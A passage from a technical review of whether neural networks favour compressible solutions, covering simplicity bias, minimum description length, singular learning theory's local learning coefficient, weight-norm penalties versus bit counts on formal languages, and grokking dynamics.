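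The linear feature leaves an average of 0.1 bits per example unexplained, because each uninformative case takes one bit to encode. In an ordinary programming language, specifying six boundaries instead of one might take 40 extra bits, so the bands would give the shorter description after about 400 examples. The networks almost certainly had far more examples than that, so they were not ideal compressors in that language.

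The prequential code, which adds up a learner's losses as examples arrive, gives a different answer. Suppose the bands don't improve a network's predictions until it has seen 5,000 examples. Its code for those examples takes about 5,000 bits. The linear feature, at 0.1 bits per example, gives a shorter total code up to about 50,000 examples. Shah and colleagues measured neither code length, but the example shows that compression can explain their result only if a feature's code length depends on the network that learns it.

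Shah and colleagues also proved that training settles on the linear feature for a network with one hidden layer and a simplified dataset. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) later rigorously defined simplicity bias for such networks in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. The bias can do harm even without an obvious shortcut. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), a model can perform worse on one group simply because that group's examples are more complex for the model, even when the data are balanced.

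### How the cheapest model changes with the amount of data

Marty and colleagues turned the worry into a quantitative prediction. They start from the expected length of a two-part code for $N$ labels: $L(p)$ bits for a model $p$, plus $N$ times its average cross-entropy. The cross-entropy has two components. One is the randomness in the labels that no model can remove, which is the same for every candidate. The other, $D(p)$, is the number of excess bits per example that the model costs because its probabilities differ from the true ones. Only the excess affects the choice, so the compressor minimizes

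$$L(p) + N\,D(p).$$

On a plot against $N$, each model is a straight line that starts at $L(p)$ and rises with slope $D(p)$. A crude model starts low and climbs steeply, while an accurate but complex one starts high and stays nearly flat. The lines for models 1 and 2 cross at

$$N^* = \frac{L(p_2)-L(p_1)}{D(p_1)-D(p_2)},$$

which is the extra length of the better model divided by the bits it saves per example. The critical dataset size in Varma and colleagues' theory is a similar crossing, measured in parameter norm.

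Marty and colleagues apply this to data from a mixture of environments, such as bird photographs from several sites, and compare three models. A shortcut uses a simple feature whose connection with the label varies between sites, such as water in the background. A robust rule uses features whose connection with the label is the same at every site, such as feathers and claws. A cue-using model uses subtle cues to identify a photograph's site, then applies whatever correlations hold there.

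Suppose the shortcut takes 200 bits and costs 0.2 excess bits per example, the robust rule takes 2,000 bits and costs 0.02, and the cue-using model takes 12,000 bits and has no excess cost. These are the total lengths in bits, leaving out the randomness that no model can remove:

| Training examples | Shortcut | Robust rule | Cue-using model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 2,020 | 12,000 |
| 10,000 | 2,200 | 2,200 | 12,000 |
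| 100,000 | 20,200 | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| 500,000 | 100,200 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 200,200 | 22,000 | 12,000 |

The robust rule gives the shortest total encoding between 10,000 and 500,000 examples, a range Marty and colleagues call the robustness window. Below 10,000 examples, the rule saves fewer bits than the extra 1,800 it requires. Above 500,000, the cue-using model saves more than the extra 10,000 bits it requires, so the compressor switches to that model, which may fail at any new site.

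The window can also be empty. If the robust rule took 11,000 bits instead of 2,000, it would not beat the shortcut until 60,000 examples. The compressor would already have switched from the shortcut to the cue-using model at 59,000, so it would not select the robust rule at any amount of data.

The upper bound is the more serious challenge to the previous position, because it means more data can make a model less reliable. But it exists only if the cues carry information about the training labels that the rule misses. In modular addition, the exact rule predicts every label perfectly, so a more complex model can't improve on it. Real labels contain mistakes and omissions that often follow local patterns, such as one site repeatedly mislabeling a species. A model that learns those patterns compresses the data better than the true rule does.

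Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the dataset can act as regularization, because fragile cues then take more bits to encode than they save. They also conclude that pretraining on diverse data may help, because a pretrained network already contains some of the structure a robust rule needs. If pretraining cut the rule from 2,000 bits to 500, the lower bound would fall from 10,000 examples to about 1,700. This assumes that pretraining doesn't also reduce the bits needed for the shortcut or the cues, which it easily could.

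### Colored digits

To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained small networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was below 5. Each image was red or green. In one environment, green went with the label "below 5" and red with the other label, and in a second the colors were reversed.

In the test of the lower bound, three quarters of the images came from the first environment, so color predicted the label 75% of the time. A model that uses only color therefore needs 0.81 bits per label. Reading the shape perfectly would reduce that to zero, but color is much easier to learn.

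In the test of the upper bound, the two environments were equally common, so color alone carried no information about the label. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels at random, so a model that uses only shape can reach at most 85% accuracy and needs at least 0.61 bits per label. Each image also had a watermark, a column of 32 pixels at its right edge, taken from a list of 50 random patterns for its environment. A network that memorizes all 100 patterns can identify an image's environment and then use the color to predict the label exactly, even when the label was flipped.

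The researchers estimated $L(p)$ for each feature with the prequential method, on data in which they had shuffled all the other features. They included partly trained networks as candidates, since a network that recognizes digit shapes only roughly may give a shorter total description than one that recognizes them well. Separately, they trained networks on the intact data and checked which feature mattered most to each network's accuracy. They took the dataset size at which the most important feature changed as the observed switch.

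Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switches correlated at 0.976. As expected, networks switched from color to shape sooner when color was less reliable, and from shape to watermarks later when the list of watermarks was longer. Reliance on shape peaked at intermediate dataset sizes and then declined, as the theory predicts for a robustness window.

The switches were gradual, although the theory predicts abrupt ones. Marty and colleagues suggest that near a crossing, a hybrid of part of the complex feature and what remains useful in the simple one may do better than either alone. Their calculation omits such hybrids because each candidate uses only its own features. Most real tasks have many partly predictive features that interact, so it may often be impossible to tell which one a network is using.

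The researchers measured how hard each feature is to learn by how quickly the same kind of network learns it alone, then predicted which feature the network would use when several were available. This is a real prediction because it combines learning speed with accuracy and gets the dataset size about right. But the high correlation shows only that the features networks use are consistent with how quickly those networks learn each one, not that networks favor whatever has a short description in some neutral language.

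Weight decay was probably not the cause either. With the learning rate and weight decay that Marty and colleagues used, the standard implementation shrinks each weight by one part in ten million per step. At that rate, halving a weight would take about seven million steps, or nearly 1,600 passes through the 280,000 digits. Training stopped after three passes without enough improvement, so the bias toward simple features presumably came from the architecture and gradient descent.

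### Complexity as volume

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks, leads to a similar trade-off. It concerns Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability distribution over all possible weight settings and gives more probability to settings that make the observed data likely. A solution's share of the updated distribution, called the posterior, depends on how well it fits the data and how many nearby weight settings fit almost as well.

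The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures the second part. Near a solution, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the solution's own loss shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^\lambda$ as $\epsilon$ approaches zero. The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. If a network has two weights and changing either one raises the loss quadratically, $\lambda$ is 1. If one of the weights has no effect on the loss, $\lambda$ is 1/2, and the volume shrinks more slowly. With $n$ examples, only settings within about $1/n$ of the best loss remain plausible. Their volume is about $n^{-\lambda}$, and its negative logarithm is $\lambda \log n$.

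Adding the cost of imperfect fit gives Watanabe's formula for the free energy of a solution $u$. The lower the free energy, the larger the solution's share of the posterior:

$$F_n(u) \approx n\,\ell_n(u) + \lambda(u)\log n.$$

Here $\ell_n(u)$ is the average loss in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits), and the formula omits terms that grow more slowly. The formula resembles the two-part code, except that the complexity term now grows slowly with the amount of data. For a well-behaved statistical model with $d$ parameters, $\lambda$ is $d/2$, which gives the familiar $\tfrac{1}{2}\log n$ per parameter. Neural networks have many redundant weight settings, so their LLC can be much lower than $d/2$.

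Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) proved in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that there is a two-part code whose length exceeds the ideal by $\lambda \log n$, apart from smaller terms. The code gives shorter codewords to functions that occupy more of the network's parameter space, much as a randomly initialized network gives simple functions a higher probability. The proof assumes that some setting of the weights exactly reproduces the true distribution of the data, which is unlikely to hold for language.

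Urdshals and colleagues also compared the LLC with practical compression in Pythia, a family of openly available language models. They rounded every weight to one of a limited set of values and looked for the fewest values that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. They estimated the LLC by randomly changing the weights near their trained values and measuring the average rise in loss. Across a wide range of training checkpoints, from models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, those with higher LLCs needed more values. A straight line fitted the relationship with an $R^2$ of 0.98.

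This is good evidence that LLC estimates reflect how compressible a network is, but it is less conclusive than it looks in the figure. Both quantities rose during training, and any two quantities that rise together will show a strong relationship. The fit also leaves out some checkpoints. Urdshals and colleagues add that the estimates depend on the settings of the estimation procedure and probably differ from the true values, which nobody knows for large transformers.

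### When a worse fit wins

Suppose one solution is simpler and another is more accurate. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, whose concern is that aligned behavior may be the complex solution, give the condition under which the posterior prefers the simpler one:

$$\frac{n}{\log n} < \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta\ell}.$$

Here $\Delta\lambda$ is the amount by which the accurate solution's LLC is higher, and $\Delta\ell$ is the amount by which its loss is lower. If the LLC gap is 50 and the loss gap is 0.01 nats, the right-hand side is 5,000 and the switch comes near $n = 54{,}500$. At that point, the accurate solution's extra complexity adds $50 \times \ln 54{,}500 \approx 545$ nats, and the simpler solution's worse predictions add $0.01 \times 54{,}500 = 545$ nats.

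The timing of the switch is sensitive to the loss gap. If the gap were 0.001 nats, the switch would come at about 670,000 examples. A simpler solution that is wrong only in rare cases has almost the same average loss as the accurate one, so it can remain preferable until the number of examples is very large. Those rare cases may matter most after deployment.

This result supports the position because it shows that a preference for adequate approximations doesn't depend on two-part codes. But neither formula determines which solution is simpler. Both apply equally well if the solution that generalizes is the simpler one, as it was in the most detailed test of the Bayesian version.

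### A task where the simpler solution generalized

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on sequences of 16 pairs $(x, y)$. In each sequence, $y$ was a weighted sum of the eight entries of $x$, plus noise. The weights, which form a task vector $\mathbf{t}$, stayed the same within a sequence but varied between sequences. The transformer had to predict each $y$ from the pairs before it, so it had to infer the task within each sequence.

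The researchers drew the training tasks from a fixed set of $M$ vectors, with $M$ ranging from 1 to 32,768. They also trained a network on an unlimited supply of tasks. There are two natural ways to make the predictions. Ridge regression estimates the task vector from the pairs so far by least squares, with a small L2 penalty that pulls the estimate toward zero. It needs no knowledge of the training tasks and works on new ones. The memorizing method stores all $M$ task vectors and averages them, with a weight for task $m$ of

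$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - \mathbf{t}_m^\top x_j)^2\Big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and the sum runs over the pairs so far. Stored tasks that fit those pairs badly count for almost nothing.

For any finite $M$ in this task, the memorizing method has the lowest possible average loss on the training distribution, but it does badly on new tasks. Ridge regression is the more general method, but it only approximates the memorizing method on the training distribution, with the approximation improving as $M$ grows. The memorizing method should also get more complex as $M$ grows, because it has more vectors to store, while ridge regression stays the same.

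The free-energy formula predicts three kinds of behavior, depending on the number of tasks. With few tasks, memorizing is both simpler and more accurate, so training should go straight to it. With an intermediate number, ridge regression is simpler but less accurate, so training should approach it first and leave it later. With many tasks, the gap in loss between the two is so small that training should end while still at ridge regression.

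Carroll and colleagues found all three. In networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks fell toward that of ridge regression, then rose as the networks came to rely on the stored tasks. Networks trained on at least 362 tasks ended near ridge regression, and those trained on 182 or 256 ended in between. The LLC estimates also fit the explanation, since the LLC of the memorizing networks increased with the number of tasks and overtook that of ridge regression at about the point where the temporary phase first appeared.

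The experiment supports a trade-off between accuracy and complexity, but it undercuts the assumption that the simple solution is the brittle one. With more training, the networks with 16 to 128 tasks switched from a simple general method to a complex specialized one, which made them worse on new tasks. In Marty and colleagues' terms, these networks passed the upper bound of the robustness window, although this experiment increased the number of training steps rather than the number of examples.

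### What the Bayesian account leaves out

The free-energy formula describes how the posterior changes as examples accumulate, not how gradient descent changes a network from step to step. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the most probable weights under the posterior. Applying the formula to training requires the hypothesis that later steps resemble inference from more data. The regression experiment supports this hypothesis, but nobody has derived it.

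Above the threshold, the transformers never left ridge regression, although the Bayesian account predicts that they should eventually switch to the more accurate memorizing method however large $M$ is. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the networks may lack the capacity to store so many tasks, may need longer training, or may have lost the ability to change, or that gradient descent may differ from Bayesian inference here, but their analysis did not determine the cause.

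The LLC of the memorizing networks stopped rising beyond 32 tasks, although memorizing more tasks should take more storage. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may have only partly learned the memorizing method. That would distort the comparison, because they could estimate the LLC only for trained networks, not for the two mathematical methods themselves.

The formula also has trouble explaining grokking, in which a network moves from a complex solution to a simpler one while its training loss stays about the same. If two solutions have equal loss, the formula favors the simpler one at every dataset size, so it doesn't explain why the network memorizes first. Carroll and colleagues say the lower-order terms omitted from the formula could allow for such a transition, but those terms are less well understood.

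### Changing which solution is cheap

If a feature's simplicity depends on the learner, different learners should prefer different features. Teney, Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) by changing the activation function, the nonlinear operation each unit in a network applies to its input. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, and earlier work had found that it contributes heavily to networks' bias toward simple functions.

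The researchers used a search procedure to design new activation functions. The procedure trained a network with a given function, measured the network's loss on separate validation data, adjusted the function to reduce that loss, and started again with new random weights. They applied it to pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, where either part was enough to predict the label. ReLU networks relied on the digit, and their accuracy was at chance when only the photograph was informative. Networks with the same layers but an activation function designed for the photographs relied more on the photographs.

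The shift was incomplete. Accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on photographs alone, and with enough further training the networks again relied mainly on the simple feature. The search also needed validation data in which only the photograph predicted the label. Someone who has such data already knows which feature is the shortcut, and identifying it is often the hard part in practice.

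On other tasks, Teney and colleagues found gains from making complex functions easier to learn. With the new activation functions, ordinary networks closed their usual gap with decision trees across 16 tabular datasets. On modular addition, networks learned about ten times faster, and grokking's long delay essentially disappeared. This suggests that a wave-like rule is hard for a ReLU network to learn because of the network's design, which would help explain why real transformers need so many more examples than a 500-bit rule should require. But some of the faster networks lost test accuracy as training continued, while ReLU networks that had grokked stayed accurate.

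A stronger simplicity bias can also improve performance on out-of-distribution data. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) adjusted the bias in CLIP, a family of models that learn from images paired with text. They measured the bias by how much more a model responds to coarse patterns in an image than to fine detail. Smoother activation functions strengthened it in ResNets, a common type of image network.

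A stronger simplicity bias raised the accuracy of a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 from 90.2% to 92.3% on one set of newly collected images and from 86.0% to about 87.2% on another. But when Chang and colleagues used a standard attack that makes small changes to images to mislead the network, the stronger bias lowered accuracy from 41% to 27%. On photographs from wildlife cameras, two ResNets did best on average with a mild increase in simplicity bias, while a vision transformer, which has a stronger bias to begin with, did best with a decrease.

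## The case that weight penalties do not measure description length

Both previous positions treat trained networks as evidence about compression. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) argue in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* that a network can keep a shortcut, or learn a rule that is only roughly right, without compression having led it there. In their view, compression favors exact rules, but the usual L1 and L2 penalties don't compress, because they measure how large the weights are and not how much information they hold.

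### How much a small weight can hold

A single weight can hold any amount of information if it has enough digits. For example, the formula

$$\sum_i \frac{2w_i+1}{4^i}$$

packs a list of zeros and ones $w_1, w_2, \dots$ into one number. The list 1, 0, 1 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64. Longer lists need more digits, but the total always stays below 1, so under an L2 penalty a list of a million items costs less than a single weight of 1. A network could in principle hide its entire training set this way. Lan and colleagues concede that gradient descent would probably never find weights this contrived. They also have a milder problem in mind, in which a network tunes its weights very precisely to match accidents of the training sample.

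They count the digits by writing each weight as a fraction and encoding its sign, numerator and denominator. The sign takes one bit. A whole number with $k$ binary digits takes $2k+1$ bits, with $k$ ones and a zero to mark its length, followed by the digits. Abudy and colleagues, including all three of these researchers, use the same code and give 1/10 and 1117/50,000 (0.02234) as examples. The table adds 127, which matters in the next experiment.

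| Weight | L1 penalty | L2 penalty | Bits in the fraction code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 13 |
| 1117/50,000 | 0.022 | 0.0005 | 57 |
| 127 | 127 | 16,129 | 19 |

The L2 penalty on 1/10 is twenty times the penalty on 1117/50,000, but the fraction code for 1/10 is less than a quarter as long. The two measures disagree even more about 127, which is large but simple.

### Learning to count

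Lan and colleagues tested the penalties on strings of $n$ a's followed by $n$ b's, written $a^nb^n$. A network reads a string one symbol at a time and predicts the next. To predict where the string ends, it has to count.

The researchers used an LSTM, a type of network that carries a memory from one symbol to the next, and set its weights by hand. One entry in the memory goes up by 1 for each a and down by 1 for each b. The count stays exact only if the LSTM's gates, which control what enters and leaves the memory, are fully open or fully closed. That requires large weights, so they used 127 and small multiples of it. The network gives the right probabilities for every $n$.

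They then trained 3,360 LSTMs of the same size by gradient descent, varying the amount of data, the initial weights and the penalty (L1, L2 or none). Some runs also used dropout, which switches off random units during training, or early stopping, which ends training when the loss on held-out strings stops improving. The network with the lowest held-out loss had used early stopping and no penalty. Its longest training string had $n = 21$, and it was correct through $n = 72$. At $n = 73$, its count had drifted enough for it to accept a string with one b too few. On strings up to $n = 1{,}500$, it got 77.3% of the predictable symbols right.

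The hand-built network and this trained one fit the training data about equally well, so the penalty determines which scores better. With an L2 coefficient of 0.1, the hand-built network scored about 37,200 and the trained network 42. Under MDL the order was reversed: the hand-built network scored 3,920 and the trained one 5,880. (Each score is the lowest in a small neighborhood of the network.) No L2 coefficient would give the hand-built network the best score, because the best network trained without early stopping or a penalty had smaller weights and a slightly lower training loss, although its test accuracy was only 65%.

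The correct network scores worse under L2 because exact counting in an LSTM requires large weights. Weight penalties can therefore work against a rule for a reason that has little to do with information hidden in small weights.

Lan and colleagues also changed the correct network's weights along two random directions and scored the 2,601 networks on the resulting grid. The correct network scored best under MDL, while a slightly worse network, with 99.87% test accuracy, scored best under L2. But a random change turns nearly every round weight into a long fraction, so almost any network with round weights, correct or not, would score best in its own neighborhood under MDL.

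### Six formal languages

Abudy and colleagues made a broader comparison. They used six formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules:

- $a^nb^n$, and $a^nb^nc^n$, which requires two counters.
- Dyck-1, which consists of balanced parentheses, such as (()()).
- Dyck-2, which adds square brackets. A network must remember which kind of bracket it has to close next, so a counter isn't enough.
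- Arithmetic Syntax, which consists of nested sums such as ((1+1)+(1+1)).
- Toy-English, which has sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep", some with relative clauses.

For each language, the researchers had a small recurrent network, which they call the golden network, that predicts the next symbol with exactly the right probabilities. They built some of these by hand and took others from earlier searches. They tested whether each penalty would preserve the golden network or lead away from it, measuring how far a network's cross-entropy on test strings exceeded the lowest value possible for that language.

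Gradient descent can't minimize the fraction code, because a tiny change in a weight can add dozens of bits. The researchers therefore used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those with better scores. In the first experiment, each population began with one golden network among random ones, and the changes could add or remove units and connections. In the second, every network began as a copy of the golden one, and only the weights and biases could change. These are the test gaps, in percent:

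| Language | Structure: MDL | Structure: L1 | Structure: L2 | Weights only: MDL | Weights only: L1 | Weights only: L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a^nb^n$ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| $a^nb^nc^n$ | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Dyck-1 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Dyck-2 | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 11.2 |
| Arithmetic Syntax | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 5.1 |
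| Toy-English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 0.8 | 12.7 | 39.3 |

(A gap can be slightly negative because the test strings are only a finite part of the language.)

The clearest evidence that weight size and description length can move in opposite directions comes from the structure search on $a^nb^n$ under L2. The sum of squared weights fell from 15 to 2.9, while the network's description length rose from 139 bits to 600. The new network also fit the training data better than the golden network, so it would have scored better at any L2 coefficient. The same was true for $a^nb^nc^n$, Arithmetic Syntax and Toy-English.

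The Dyck-1 result is weaker evidence. The network that L2 selected had a larger sum of squares than the golden one (24.7 compared with 15), but it encoded the training data in 65 fewer bits. Any L2 coefficient above about 6.7 would have ranked the golden network higher, so the penalty may have been too weak.

In a third experiment, Abudy and colleagues trained golden networks by gradient descent on the three languages where that was possible. On Dyck-1, the test gap began at 0.8% and rose to 1.0% with no penalty, 4.4% with L2 and 5.0% with L1. The penalties were shrinking weights that the rule needed. The network wasn't memorizing, because both penalties also made it fit its training data worse. On the two counting languages, no gap exceeded 2.1%.

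### How far these results go

All three experiments started from correct solutions, so they are better evidence of which solutions an objective keeps than of which it would find. Some of the golden networks also came from searches that minimized description length, which favors MDL. The networks were tiny, and the researchers used a single random seed. With only one seed, it is unknown how much the gaps would vary between runs.

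The gaps are also mostly smaller when only the weights can change, which is closer to ordinary training. In that setting, L1 and L2 did about as well as MDL on the counting languages, and the L2 gap on Dyck-1 fell from 10.7% to 1.2%. Much of the gap in the first experiment therefore seems to come from extra units and connections, which add little to the L2 penalty if their weights are small. The main exception is Toy-English, where the L2 gap rose to 39.3%.

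A small gap doesn't prove that a network has learned the exact rule. Abudy and colleagues weight each test string by its probability, and in $a^nb^n$ the strings with $n$ above 72 have a combined probability of about 7 in a trillion, so a network that miscounted every one of them would have almost no gap. The structure search under L1 produced a network that gave zero probability to a symbol that can occur, yet its gap was only 0.2%. For the Dyck languages, the test strings have at most 10 symbols, although training strings could have up to 200.

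MDL's own failures matter most for this position. On Dyck-2, the structure search under MDL replaced the 579-bit golden network with a 327-bit approximation that needed 8.75 more bits for the training data. The second experiment had found a 490-bit network that fit the data as well as the golden one. Compared with that network, the approximation saves 163 bits on the model and adds 8.75 on the data, so selecting it was correct by MDL's standard. The 490-bit network would give the shorter total description only with nearly 19 times as much data. This is the crossover that Marty and colleagues describe, measured in actual bits.

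On Toy-English, MDL selected a network less than half as long as the golden network. The selected network fit the training data marginally better but gave zero probability to a correct next word in the test set, so it excluded a valid sentence.

### Digits that do nothing

The fraction code is also flawed, because it counts every digit of a weight, including digits that don't affect the output. When Abudy and colleagues trained the $a^nb^n$ network by gradient descent without a penalty, the description length of its weights rose from 274 bits to 5,524, although the weights hardly moved and the test gap rose only from 0.1% to 0.2%. Training had changed round numbers into nearby long fractions, and rounding them back would have removed nearly all of the increase.

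This also affects the comparison of LSTMs. Lan and colleagues converted each trained weight to the nearest fraction with a denominator of at most 1,000. Almost any network trained by gradient descent will look complicated under that procedure, even if it would work just as well with rounder weights. A fairer test would round each network's weights as far as possible without changing its behavior, then count the bits.

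*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) also reports that compressing a network's raw weights with bzip2, a standard file compressor, produced files of almost the same size throughout training. Changes in complexity became visible only after the researchers discarded unneeded detail in the weights.

### A theorem in defense of weight norms

If the trouble is that weights can have unlimited digits, limiting the digits should help. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved a result of this kind for looped transformers, which apply the same layers over and over and can run any program. Suppose every weight must be a multiple of some fixed step $\delta$. Let $K(f)$ be the Kolmogorov complexity of a function $f$, the length of its shortest program, and let $W(f)$ be the smallest sum of squared weights with which such a network can compute it. Then, as $K(f)$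 grows,

$$\frac{W(f)}{\delta^2} \sim \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}.$$

The sign $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1. The same holds for the sum of absolute weights, with $\delta$ in place of $\delta^2$.

One half of the proof turns a network into a program. Each nonzero weight adds at least $\delta^2$ to the sum of squares, so a network with a small penalty has few nonzero weights. Describing the network mostly means listing the positions of its $N$ nonzero weights, which takes about $\log_2 N$ bits per weight. The other half turns a program into a network by storing the program in the pattern of zero and nonzero weights. Musat shows that this pattern can hold almost as many bits as the list uses. A program of a million bits would correspond to roughly 50,000 nonzero weights of the smallest size.

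With a suitable coefficient, the best possible solution to the penalized training problem therefore compresses about as well as the ideal two-part code. This contradicts the general claim that norms can't measure description length. But the theorem is about very long programs, whereas the golden networks that Abudy and colleagues used take between 113 and 967 bits. The theorem also doesn't settle the case of weights with arbitrary precision, and real networks' weights have enough digits to hold a lot of hidden information before the limit on precision matters.

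The theorem also covers only the global optimum and doesn't imply that training is likely to reach it. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that random weights tend to produce simple functions, but Musat found no equivalent tendency for very wide looped networks. When their weights are drawn independently, either small norms become vanishingly rare or almost none of the networks ever output anything.

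### Objectives that gradient descent can use

The other way to repair the mismatch is to write an objective that counts bits properly and that gradient descent can still minimize. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, did this with a variational code. Alice doesn't send an exact value for each weight. She sends a probability distribution $\beta$, and the cost depends on how far it departs from a prior $\alpha$ that both sides use:

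$$\mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\big[-\log_2 p(Y \mid X; \theta)\big].$$

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and the second is the expected number needed to describe the labels. If a weight can vary a lot without affecting the output, its distribution can stay close to the prior and takes almost no bits to describe, which means that digits with no effect on the output add almost nothing to the total. The prior is a mixture of bell curves that training can adjust, so weights take fewer bits when they cluster around a few shared values.

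Shaw and colleagues proved that objectives of this kind can be asymptotically optimal. As a transformer's resources grow, its shortest code comes within a constant number of bits of the best two-part code for any dataset. Their proof uses a transformer whose weights act as an interpreter and whose learned prompt holds a program, so only the program has to get longer for a more complicated function.

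The objective was tested on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones has an odd or even number of ones. The reference was a correct program that a compiler translated directly into transformer weights.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the model | Training accuracy | Accuracy on out-of-distribution strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Cross-entropy only | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
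| Random | Variational code | about 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Compiled program | Variational code | about 870 | 100% | 100% |

Gradient descent from random weights doesn't find the exact rule, even though the objective strongly favors it. The solution it finds is more than 3,000 times as long and not much more accurate than guessing on unfamiliar strings. In a smaller network with a simpler task, Shaw and colleagues traced a similar failure to the prior, whose bell curves had merged into one during training, whereas the short solution needs several narrow ones. They suggest this collapse as one possible cause and say that other optimization methods or codes may be needed.

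The results are better on modular arithmetic, where ordinary weight decay already works. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* describes a trainable regularizer that adds noise to the weights and penalizes a measure of their complexity called spectral entropy. Networks trained with it had a shorter total description than the baselines. But all the regularized networks grokked, so the shorter description was not necessary for generalization.

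The most striking success for networks that start from random weights is on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids related by a hidden rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) trained a new network of 76,000 weights for each puzzle, using only that puzzle's data. The network turns an adjustable random input into a complete set of grids, including the missing answer. Training minimizes the bits needed to specify that input plus the bits needed to correct errors in the known grids. After 2,000 steps per puzzle, which took about 20 minutes, the method solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles. Standard image networks, each trained on only one puzzle, solved 0.75%.

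In at least one puzzle, the short description looks like the rule. The task was to color boxes by their direction from the center. By the end of training, 14 of the 18 parts of the network's input held no information. The other four held the positions of the dividing lines and a table matching colors to directions.

This is weaker evidence for MDL than it first appears, because the loss doesn't count the bits in the network's weights. Liao and Gu also designed the architecture around the puzzles, so that it treats all colors and rotations alike unless the input specifies otherwise. They argue that the architecture's length matters little because one architecture serves every puzzle, but they still supplied much of the knowledge needed for short solutions. They also gave errors more weight than the input because this worked well, so the loss isn't a strict count of bits.

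### Whether the objective is the obstacle

Abudy and colleagues argue that the objective must be at fault because capable architectures and effective optimization still produce approximations. Shaw and colleagues' parity result casts doubt on this, because a much better objective did not solve the problem. Conversely, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, obtained exact rules by gradient descent from scratch, using a squared-error loss with no description-length term.

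Their networks control an agent that moves around an unlimited grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. During training, a network receives a record of what an expert program reads, writes and does at each step, but not the program's internal state. A network trained on 25 such traces of binary addition, with numbers of up to three digits, correctly added 5,000-digit numbers, the longest the researchers tried. They also trained a controller of 4,335 weights to run other programs written on the grid. It learned from 75 traces of five programs and then ran five new ones.

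Papazov and colleagues extracted discrete programs from the trained networks and proved that the programs match the expert on inputs of any length. The proofs apply to the networks themselves only under further assumptions, which the researchers checked by experiment.

These networks had a much easier task than an LSTM learning $a^nb^n$. The grid stores the digits, so the controller needs only a fixed number of internal states, and the traces show the right action at every step. The LSTM trains only on finished strings and has to develop a counter in its own memory. Weight norms may still be a poor measure of description length, but this contrast suggests that the information in the training data and the memory available to the network can matter as much as the penalty.

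## The case that training dynamics decide, not compression

Gradient descent changes a network's weights in small steps, without comparing finished solutions, and stops making progress when the gradient is close to zero. Some researchers conclude that the outcome depends mainly on which solution the optimizer reaches first, how fast it gets there and whether it can leave again. On this view, compression would at most simplify a network that had already found the rule.

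The best evidence for this view is that researchers can produce grokking, remove it or halt it partway without changing the length of the table or the rule. Multiplying the network's output by a constant or carrying out one calculation at higher numerical precision can have such an effect. Networks can also grok without weight decay while their parameter norm rises, which Varma and colleagues' account of circuit efficiency doesn't cover.

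### From fixed features to learned ones

A network's features are the quantities that its hidden units compute from the input. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, argue that networks grok when their features start to change late in training. While the weights $w$ stay close to their initial values $w_0$, the output is approximately

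$$f(w,x) \approx f(w_0,x) + \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

The gradient in this formula stays the same throughout training, so the network behaves like a linear model with fixed random features. It can fit the training data by reweighting those features. This is called lazy training. In the rich regime, the weights move far enough for the features themselves to change.

Kumar and colleagues' main example is a small network that learns to square a hidden combination of its $D$ inputs. A linear model using the network's initial features needs on the order of $D^2$ examples, while a network that adapts its features needs on the order of $D$. When the number of examples is between these two, the network first fits the training set using unsuitable features, and its test loss rises. Later the hidden weights line up with the right combination and test loss falls. The researchers used plain gradient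 descent without weight decay, and the parameter norm increased. They found the same pattern in a network with one hidden layer that learned addition modulo 23.

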